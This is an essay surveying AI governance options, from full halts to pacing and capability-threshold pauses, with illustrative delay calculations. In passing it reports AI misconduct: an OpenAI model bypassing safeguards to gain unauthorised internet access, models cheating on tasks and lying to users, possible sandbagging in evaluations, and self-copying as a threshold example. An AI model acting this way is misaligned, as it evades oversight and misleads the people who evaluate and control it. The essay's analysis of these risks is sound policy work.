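# Options between a full halt to AI development and carrying on

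## The two ends of the range and the four kinds of measure between them

Proposals to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) range from rules that companies write for themselves to a worldwide ban on making AI more capable. Most deal with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and with the superintelligence they may lead to, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has an alignment plan for superintelligence, which would be a worked-out method, with evidence that it would work, for making the system act as its designers intended. People disagree about what follows from this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, drafted a treaty that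 would stop frontier development until researchers solve the problem. They think this could take decades. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the industry to go more slowly instead.

In March 2023, thousands of scientists and businesspeople signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking AI companies to pause for six months. *Pause For Thought* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the request as a compromise nobody really supported.

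The choice became practical in 2026, when people inside the companies began to ask for restraint. In July employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that their companies might be close to automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, since competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Late in the summer an internal OpenAI model bypassed its security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according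 to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a law. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Neither proposal would stop development, as the Spanish-language news site Diario TI observed in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

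### How a company makes a frontier model

Work on a frontier model starts with pre-training. Thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data, and at each step an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. The weights are the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Engineers don't write that behaviour in, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give the model a particular goal, or say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. A developer therefore learns what a model can do mostly by testing it afterwards.

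In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program. A human or automatic grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour what scored well. This is part of post-training, and a company can use it to keep improving an existing model without a new pre-training run. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty accounts for this by giving post-training its own limit, lower than the one for training in general.

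The company's own staff then use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing such use, says that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Employees may also get a different version from the one customers will get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers design to comply with any request. It also describes internal systems that can execute code, launch training runs and write to experimental code, and these permissions allow a model to help build its successor.

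The company later releases the model by selling access to it or publishing its weights. Customers usually get a version with content filters, usage restrictions and training that makes it refuse certain requests. Running a finished model to get answers is called inference. It happens both during internal use and after release, and it also uses chips.

A rule can act at any of these points. The later it acts, the more a regulator can know about the model.

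| Where the rule acts | Example | What a regulator could know by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before pre-training | A legal limit on computing power | The planned size of the run, but not the model's abilities |
| During training | Inspectors under MIRI's draft examine the model at checkpoints and can pause the run | Early test results |
| Start of internal use | A compulsory risk assessment, as Amodei proposes | Fuller test results, with little record of actual use |
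| Release | Most of today's legal duties | Test results and the company's own experience with the model |
| Inference | Monitoring of the chips that run the model | How the model behaves in wide use |

By the time a model reaches the public, its developer may have used it for months, possibly to work on the next model. Yet current regulation requires very little disclosure about internal development and use, and its obligations apply mainly once a model is released externally, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that companies may increasingly cut back external release to gain a competitive advantage. A company that kept its best model to itself would then fall outside most of the rules. The gap may be narrower than this suggests, because most of the definitions of "deploy" that *AI Behind Closed Doors* examines could cover more than public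 or commercial release, and some explicitly include internal use. Amodei has outlined a law that would let regulators block a training run, an internal use or a release that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Limits are hardest to introduce at inference, when a trained model is being run. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive inspection. They therefore want the limits in place before anyone trains such a model.

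### Carrying on, and stopping altogether

At one end of the range, governments leave AI development and the main decisions about it to the companies. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls this arrangement "light-touch" and treats it as close to the situation in April 2026. The arrangement involves more restraint than the name suggests. The major developers test their models before release and also use outside testers. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, an AI safety nonprofit, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and it later moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January.

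All of this depends on decisions that the companies can reverse. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them. A legal duty to report would not necessarily change much either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but cannot see how to specify one that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. His example is Anthropic, which in his account wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept a separate policy "for real".

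At the other end, a full halt would stop all work that makes the most capable AI more capable. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power, which is less than developers had already used for several well-known models. It would also restrict research into better training methods. The drafters think research bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no way to avoid this one because AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so progress could continue through one if only the other were limited.

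The halt leaves existing AI in use. A hospital or software firm could keep using its chatbot after the treaty took effect, provided that any large cluster of chips running it was in a monitored facility, but could not expect a more capable successor. Smaller training runs could continue, though the larger of these would need official approval and be subject to inspection.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. MIRI therefore separates the halt from what it calls an off switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development. Governments could build this machinery before they agree on whether to use it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees made a similar request, but for machinery to slow development down.

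### Four kinds of measure

A conditional pause begins when someone detects a specified capability or risk and ends when a specified condition is met. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which a rule takes effect. Under one of Amodei's five principles for legislation, a qualified government agency would set thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for these thresholds. Amodei rejects pausing as a general policy, but his proposal is effectively a conditional pause because the block starts at a threshold and lifts when safety work catches up.

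Caps limit what developers may build. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which people worried about AI discussed a simple version, a ban on models that used more training compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. An inspector can check such a limit without knowing what the model can do. The weakness of a fixed cap is that it admits more capable models every year, because algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

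A capability ceiling avoids that problem by limiting how capable an AI may become, however its developers trained it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). OpenAI's essay proposes a ceiling that would rise over time. The difficulty with a ceiling is measurement, since somebody has to determine how capable a system is before the limit can be applied.

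Slowdowns lower the speed of progress without stopping it. Since mid-2026 the common word for this has been "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He expects progress to seem fast even so. One example of a slowdown is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to develop later ones. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14, as The Straits Times reported.

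The fourth approach sets different rules for narrow AI and general agents. Narrow AI is built for one field or task and lacks broad competence. A general agent has broad competence and pursues goals over many steps with little supervision. A government could license software that reads medical scans and forbid a system that can do any office job unaided. MIRI's draft similarly permits narrow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

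As that permission shows, a proposal can combine more than one kind of measure. MIRI's treaty would halt AI development through a compute cap but exempt narrow AI, while Amodei's outline includes both a waiting period and a conditional pause.

### Four questions to ask of each measure

Two measures with the same name can have very different effects, depending on what each restricts, what triggers it, what ends it and who must comply.

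A restriction may apply to computing power, ability, research or a particular use of a model, and which of these it applies to determines what a developer can still do. A company under a compute cap may keep looking for better algorithms, while one in a waiting period may train whatever it likes but can't use its newest model to help develop later ones.

Some measures need no trigger, such as MIRI's treaty, which would apply from the day it entered into force. A conditional pause depends on someone noticing that a model has crossed the threshold, and the available tests may not reveal it. MIRI warns that models may deliberately underperform in evaluations and that their capabilities may grow faster than researchers can write new benchmarks. Scher and colleagues see this uncertainty as a reason to set conservative limits now.

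The measures differ most in how they end. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have ended on a fixed date, and *Pause For Thought* explains why few people in the later debate wanted that. Most expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run, so the pause might have changed nothing. It could also have produced an overhang, in which chips, data or methods build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

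Other measures end when a condition is met. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A regulator might instead ask for a safety case, which is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The Casar–Sanders ban would have no end. A temporary measure can also outlast its purpose. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to moratoria on above-ground nuclear tests and on some genetic engineering that began as temporary and became permanent.

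The measures also differ in who must comply. Anthropic's waiting period binds only Anthropic. Amodei's law would bind frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, and OpenAI's standards would rest on agreement among the developers. MIRI wants every country to join its treaty eventually, starting with the United States and China. A developer that restrains itself alone may not know whether its rivals are doing the same. Altman and Brockman cite OpenAI's September pause as a safety decision that the company had to make without that knowledge, and that put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

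## Whether having no alignment plan calls for a complete stop

People who want a full halt often rest their case on the lack of an alignment plan. That fact doesn't lead to a halt by itself. The complete argument has four premises:

1. Nobody has a trustworthy method for aligning a superintelligence.
2. Building one without such a method risks a catastrophe.
3. Nobody can tell beforehand which step in AI development will cross the line into that danger.
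4. No measure short of a full halt would keep development below the line for long enough.

Premises 1 and 2 imply only that nobody should build superintelligence yet. A company could accept both and still train its next model if it was confident that the model would stay well below a dangerous level of capability.

The conclusion "stop now" also depends on premises 3 and 4. If researchers could recognise the dangerous step in advance, developers could continue and halt just before it. Even if researchers couldn't, a limit set far below any plausible danger might hold for decades, and developers could work below it without knowing exactly where the danger began.

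Development may need to stop some way before superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because such systems might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. A developer would then have to recognise the system that could start this process, and that system may look much like the models before it.

Anyone who proposes an intermediate measure therefore rejects premise 3 or premise 4. Conditional pauses and capability ceilings work only if somebody can measure how close a model is to the danger, so their supporters have to reject premise 3. Supporters of compute caps, slowdowns and rules that favour narrow AI can accept premise 3, but they reject premise 4 because they believe their measure would hold back the dangerous systems for long enough.

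The argument for a halt also depends on the halt lasting long enough and on the safety gained outweighing what people would lose by waiting. Its supporters don't always state these assumptions.

### How well the evidence supports the first two premises

There is strong evidence that nobody has an alignment method. Seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, and found that the industry was weakest on existential safety, the category for threats to humanity's survival. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings or its written reasoning may detect a problem without preventing it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges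 even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades rest largely on public documents and company disclosures, so a company with a secret method could have scored badly. But the companies don't claim to have one. In early November, Anthropic said it did not expect Claude to be able to safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, according to a statement by Amodei that Mowshowitz reproduces.

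People disagree much more about how likely a catastrophe would be. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, partly because even their best efforts have not solved easier problems, such as stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying to users.

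Newer results weaken that last point somewhat. The safety startup Gray Swan tested how often models exploit loopholes in a task instead of completing it. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, which suggests that at least one developer can make this kind of cheating rare. But the test had only 25 scenarios, and good behaviour from a model that humans can still check is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it could recognise a test and outwit the people running it.

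### Where the main positions differ

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold the strongest form of these premises. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would cause human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), summarises their proposal as a worldwide ban, with no end date, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. He adds that they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

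Their halt would have to be long because they doubt that humans can solve alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would use the time to produce smarter humans first. Joe Carlsmith calls this strategy "pause and enhance" in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he writes in a personal capacity, though he works at Anthropic. He expects it to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains, since researchers would have to develop the technique, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the alignment work.

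Scher and colleagues argue for a halt from less extreme assumptions. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments strictly regulate nuclear power over risks hundreds of times less likely. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but they want an agreement that could last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Governments could still shorten the agreement if alignment turned out to be easy.

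Amodei disagrees mainly with premise 4. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well governments oversee them, and that the right choices can make it very small. In his view, slower development with compulsory testing would leave enough time to make those choices. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if others stopped. He doesn't rule out a halt, and writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It is unclear how far to rely on this statement, because the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels.

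The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks Amodei has the timescale wrong. Its response to his essay, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. This reason to stop now doesn't depend on premise 3, because the pause is partly a way to show that the United States is serious, and it would make sense even if researchers could see the dangerous step coming.

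Carlsmith prioritizes gaining the ability to stop, which he calls "building the brakes". He addresses people who oppose restraint but admit that humanity will need more time to survive in some realistic scenarios. Without the ability to stop, he says, their plan for those scenarios is to die. Having that ability does not commit anyone to stopping immediately, so a person who doubts premise 3 or 4 can still want it.

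Carlsmith also thinks proposals for a halt pay too little attention to how it would end. He distinguishes red-lighting (stopping dangerous development) from green-lighting (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Some halt advocates plan only for red-lighting and leave green-lighting until later. He would rather have standing rules that apply at each new level of capability, because he doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem once and for all during a single pause. He accepts that green-lighting may prove too complicated at first, and that a regime without it could still be worthwhile if the danger were extreme.

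Mowshowitz has a further objection to superintelligence, which would remain even if someone found an alignment method. Many people in AI say they don't want to hand control of the world to AI systems, but he knows of no stable way to keep control after building a superintelligence. The only alternative he finds less bad is not to build one, and in his weekly post *AI #197* he calls it "kind of insane" to keep trying to. This objection supports the narrower conclusion that superintelligence should not be built. An argument for stopping today's development also needs a claim about how close that development is to superintelligence.

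Mowshowitz also finds a gap in the more hopeful plans. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes to stay in control by improving monitoring and alignment step by step, and by using trustworthy AI to keep untrustworthy AI in check. According to Mowshowitz, even this plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

### How much a delay improves the odds

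Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long researchers will need. A simple calculation can illustrate the consequences, though its numbers are invented and it is not a forecast.

Suppose researchers have the same small chance of finding a working method every month. The time until they succeed then follows an exponential distribution. If finding a method takes *m* years on average, the chance of finding one during a delay of *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

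| Length of the delay | Chance of success if a method takes 10 years on average | Chance of success if it takes 2 years on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 3% | 15% |
| 2 years | 18% | 63% |
| 10 years | 63% | 99% |

Lifland estimates that the waiting period Amodei recommends would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by roughly four months. The economist Li Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Amodei suggested slower progress could gain up to two years.

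If finding a method takes two years on average, a two-year slowdown is more likely than not to be enough. If it takes ten years on average, a two-year slowdown fails more than four times in five, and researchers would need about 30 years to have a 95% chance of success. Someone who believes the ten-year figure has good reason to accept premise 4, because few measures short of a halt could plausibly last 30 years, although a halt might not last that long either.

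Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Suppose a government gives each a 50% chance and imposes a two-year pause. The chance of finding a method during the pause is then 41%. If the two years pass without one, the government should raise its probability that the problem is the harder kind to 69%, and should expect to wait another seven and a half years, up from six at the start. A pause with a fixed end date would therefore end when the evidence for extending it was stronger than when the pause began.

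The model leaves out a great deal:

- A method may not exist, in which case no delay is long enough.
- Research builds on earlier research, so the chance of success probably changes from year to year. A halt could also change it, by denying researchers abler models to study or by freeing people and chips for safety work.
- Partial success counts for nothing in the model, although an imperfect method might still lower the risk.
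- Researchers might find a method and not be able to show that it works, or mistake a bad one for a good one.
- Researchers also have the time that would have passed anyway. If superintelligence is three years off and a method takes ten on average, they have a 26% chance without any delay. Adding two years raises it to 39%, a gain of 13 percentage points and not 18.

### Stopping early or stopping late

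People who accept that AI development may have to stop still disagree about when. Scher and colleagues want to stop early because dangerous capabilities are hard to predict, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could surprise a regulator who relied on the trend. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce, since more chips spread around the world and governments may build secret AI facilities.

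In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero argues against stopping early. He thinks preparation is most useful in a "critical window", when AI is close to a dangerous capability but doesn't yet have it. Alignment researchers could then experiment on systems much like the ones they fear and get more help from AI. An earlier pause would use up time when this work is less productive and prevent people from learning where the window is.

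Calero gives the example of a six-month pause on large training runs. Developers would reach the window six months later but pass through it at the same speed, so they would spend no more time in it. A slowdown adds time there only if it remains in force while they pass through. Calero therefore prefers limits that a government can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in.

The longer developers stay in the window, the greater the risk that thieves steal a model's weights or that dangerous capabilities spread. Calero also concedes that people in a critical window will probably be unsure whether they are in one. If so, they may also be unsure when they are about to leave it, which is the difficulty described in premise 3.

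Much therefore depends on how useful AI would be to alignment researchers. Carlsmith thinks AI's help is essential because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, and he regards automated alignment research as a main purpose of any pause. Scher and colleagues object that the first AI systems able to do such research may not solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. They also argue that researchers would need good grounds to believe either that the systems were aligned or that they could get useful work from misaligned ones, and that this would already require part of the method they are looking for. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for this research but accepts that people may not be able to trust its work.

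Returning to the earlier illustration, suppose an alignment method takes ten years on average to develop with today's AI and five with more capable AI, and that a government can impose a single two-year pause. An early pause has an 18% chance of producing a method and a late one 33%. But the late pause helps only if the government imposes it in time, so it is the better choice only if the chance of that is above 55%. If more capable AI made researchers ten times as fast instead of twice as fast, a late pause would be better even with a 21% chance of stopping in time. These figures again leave out a lot, including the possibility of pausing early and then again later.

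Gan studies the same choice with a more detailed model, in which operating the current AI system adds risk every month and moving to a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability. A pause removes the second danger but not the first. A late pause leaves the developer running a more capable and therefore more dangerous system, and it cannot undo risks the developer has already taken. But safety research done later may be more productive, and its results have less time to become outdated.

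Under one policy Gan examines, a developer first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its original development path a fixed number of months late. Its supply of chips grows during the delay, so the original path takes a smaller share of them and leaves the rest for more safety work. In Gan's scenario computing power quadruples in a year, so after a one-year delay, research that would have taken half of the developer's chips takes only an eighth.

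The scenario caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and allows development to fall at most 12 months behind. If safety research is just productive enough for a temporary stop to meet both limits, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But the scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If the reduction is less than 57% of what Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits, and the developer would have to accept more risk or a longer delay.

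### What builds up during a pause

A pause on large training runs creates an overhang that includes better chips and more efficient methods. Calero calls the burst of progress after the pause a snapback. Capabilities rise faster for a while, though not all the way to where they would have been without the pause. If the snapback happens in the critical window, developers spend less time there than if nobody had paused.

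The size of the overhang depends on how long and how strict the pause was. Its effect also depends on timing, since a burst of progress that ends before AI reaches the critical window doesn't shorten the time spent in it. The overhang is a strong objection to short pauses far from the danger. It is a weaker objection to a pause that lasts until researchers have an alignment method, because they would then be ready for the faster progress afterward.

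During a long pause, the greater problem is enforcement. As algorithms improve, more people can reach the forbidden level of capability, and a country that breaks the rules gains a bigger lead. Carlsmith illustrates this with an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer stands still, a rogue project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, since fewer people would work on it with fewer chips, but automated research could speed it up again.

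A government could respond by letting capabilities rise faster or by restricting the work that feeds the overhang. Scher and colleagues take the second approach by restricting research, but Calero thinks that approach would be very costly. If the restrictions worked, a full halt would build up less overhang than a pause on training alone, but the chips would remain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that still had chips could break the treaty and build a superintelligence quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if everyone had dismantled their chips and chip factories.

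Verifying that nobody is secretly doing algorithmic research is harder than finding a large data centre, and Carlsmith considers this a serious and possibly insurmountable obstacle to a decades-long halt. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably prevent anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, mostly by controlling chips. He also expects those first years to be the most valuable for alignment research. If he is right, the case for a decades-long halt has a serious problem even if premise 4 is true, because that halt might end too soon too.

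### The cost of waiting

A delay also postpones whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. Bostrom has made the most detailed case that this matters. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects a superintelligence to be able to prevent most of these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, when refusing it is also dangerous.

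His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises average life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

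The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so the 97% limit is not an argument against waiting a few years for a safer version.

Bostrom considers that question separately and reaches less extreme conclusions. Under most of his assumptions, the best delay is less than ten years, and sometimes zero. It is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little. But if the initial risk is very high and safety research barely reduces it, the best choice in his model is never to build superintelligence.

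Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to the brink of superintelligence and pausing briefly before full deployment. That works only if people can recognise the brink when they reach it, so anyone who accepts premise 3 has to reject the plan.

All of this counts only the interests of people already alive. In a comment under the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue this was the correct standpoint. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction and should be willing to wait longer. Bostrom notes that in earlier work he found that even very long delays could in theory be best from that wider standpoint, if they made extinction less likely.

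Carlsmith uses lower background risks than Bostrom. He puts the yearly risk of death at 0.75%, since around 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, whereas Bostrom assumes 2.5%. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve this for at least some years, though perhaps not for decades.

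A second example, again with invented numbers, shows how much these choices affect the answer. Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, and each year of research would remove about a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting is better as long as the yearly fall in that risk is greater than the background risk multiplied by the chance that superintelligence would turn out well.

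| What the delay puts at risk | Background risk per year | Risk from AI at which waiting stops paying | Length of the wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives of existing people, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Lives of existing people, with Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 7% | 20 years |
| Survival of civilisation, with Carlsmith's estimate | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

The calculation assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove the background risk entirely, that research never runs into diminishing returns and that nobody breaks the halt. Each assumption could be wrong. The background risk could also change during the wait. Carlsmith points out that AI may make it easier to cause a biological catastrophe, which would make a long delay more dangerous. For the same reason, he thinks it may be better for any pause to happen before AI spreads those abilities.

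The risks of waiting also affect when a halt should end. Some advocates want a formal proof of safety, or an overwhelming consensus, before development resumes. Carlsmith thinks standards this high could prolong a halt past the point where another year would add more risk than it removed. He would have governments keep making this comparison, and accept that the right time to resume might come while some risk of misalignment remained.

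## Pauses triggered by capability thresholds

A conditional pause lets developers carry on until one of their models shows a dangerous ability. A government worried about AI breaking into hospitals and power grids might proceed as follows:

1. It chooses the ability it wants to guard against, here breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help.
2. It sets a threshold, such as success against half of a set of realistic test networks.
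3. Testers measure each new model.
4. If a model passes the threshold, its developer stops training and using it.
5. The developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with hacking and better protection against theft of the model's weights.
6. The developer gives the government evidence that the safeguards are good enough.
7. The government allows work to resume, and the rule applies again at the next threshold.

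AI companies have made voluntary promises of this kind since 2023, and policy researchers call them if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to the first version of a product, because companies publish them while they are still vague, then notice the problems and revise them. He thinks research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. He therefore suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous the early versions are and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies settle the questions they left open.

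### The case for waiting for a trigger

In the 2023 debate, supporters of a conditional pause compared it with an immediate ban on models above a fixed size. Much like Calero, they argued that a later pause gives safety researchers more capable models to study. They also made a political argument. Evidence of danger should be clearer by the time a model passes a threshold, so governments and the public may accept a longer pause than they would today. A company can also agree to the rule without stopping any of its current work. Almost everyone accepts that nobody should build a very dangerous system, so the only remaining question is which systems are very dangerous.

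These supporters conceded that a conditional pause is harder to explain than a ban and easier to game. They expected that the leading companies would at first care enough about safety not to game it. They suggested setting the threshold low to reduce the chance of missing the danger. For example, a developer might have to stop once a model could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

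A report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a milder version for automated AI research. The government would specify which research activities could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or wider use of existing AI. AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

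IFP expects concrete thresholds to make compromise easier, because much of the disagreement is about how far AI can speed up AI research. Someone who thinks the speed-up will never be large loses nothing by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it is. IFP also worries that if nobody prepares and serious harm occurs, politicians might adopt a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centres. The policy writer Anton Leicht similarly predicts in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that governments will at some point try to control the speed of AI, and that they will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one.

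Legislators need to have the whole procedure in place before a model passes the threshold, because laws take months or years to come into effect and treaties usually take longer. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, goes further. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters most (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

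### Choosing an ability and a threshold

The threshold should be low enough that a model just past it cannot yet cause the catastrophe, since nobody will know the model has passed until testers finish their work. But if the threshold is too low, the pause begins while models are still harmless and loses most of its advantages over a ban.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed compulsory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the rules would cover only developers who trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would eventually replace the computing threshold with a capability threshold, to allow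 for algorithmic progress.

Cybersecurity is the easiest of the four to set a threshold for, because testers can build a copy of a real network and see whether the model breaks in. Setting a threshold for automated AI research is much harder. IFP divides it into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth trying. Researchers can measure software engineering fairly well, but the evidence on research taste is less clear.

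A government could instead measure the pace of AI progress and begin a pause when it speeds up by an agreed amount. IFP reports conflicting measurements of this pace. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that progress sped up with its Mythos models, while independent benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A regulator using such a threshold would have had to decide which measurements to believe, when one set came from the company it might have to stop.

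### Measuring whether a model has passed

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of general ability. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long skilled humans need for each. A model with a time horizon of ten hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human ten hours.

In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. If a law required a pause at 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the threshold on the first estimate and well past it on the other two.

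When a model cheats on a task, neither counting the attempt as a failure nor counting it as a success is obviously right. The model hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to do it honestly, and fooling the grader can itself require considerable skill.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is a factor of about 24, or a little over four and a half doublings. That is about 32 months of progress at the doubling time of roughly seven months that IFP cites, or a year and a half at the UK AI Security Institute's more recent estimate of about four months, from May 2026. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A regulator could allow for these uncertainties by setting the threshold very low, but a margin of four doublings might start the pause more than a year before the danger that justified it.

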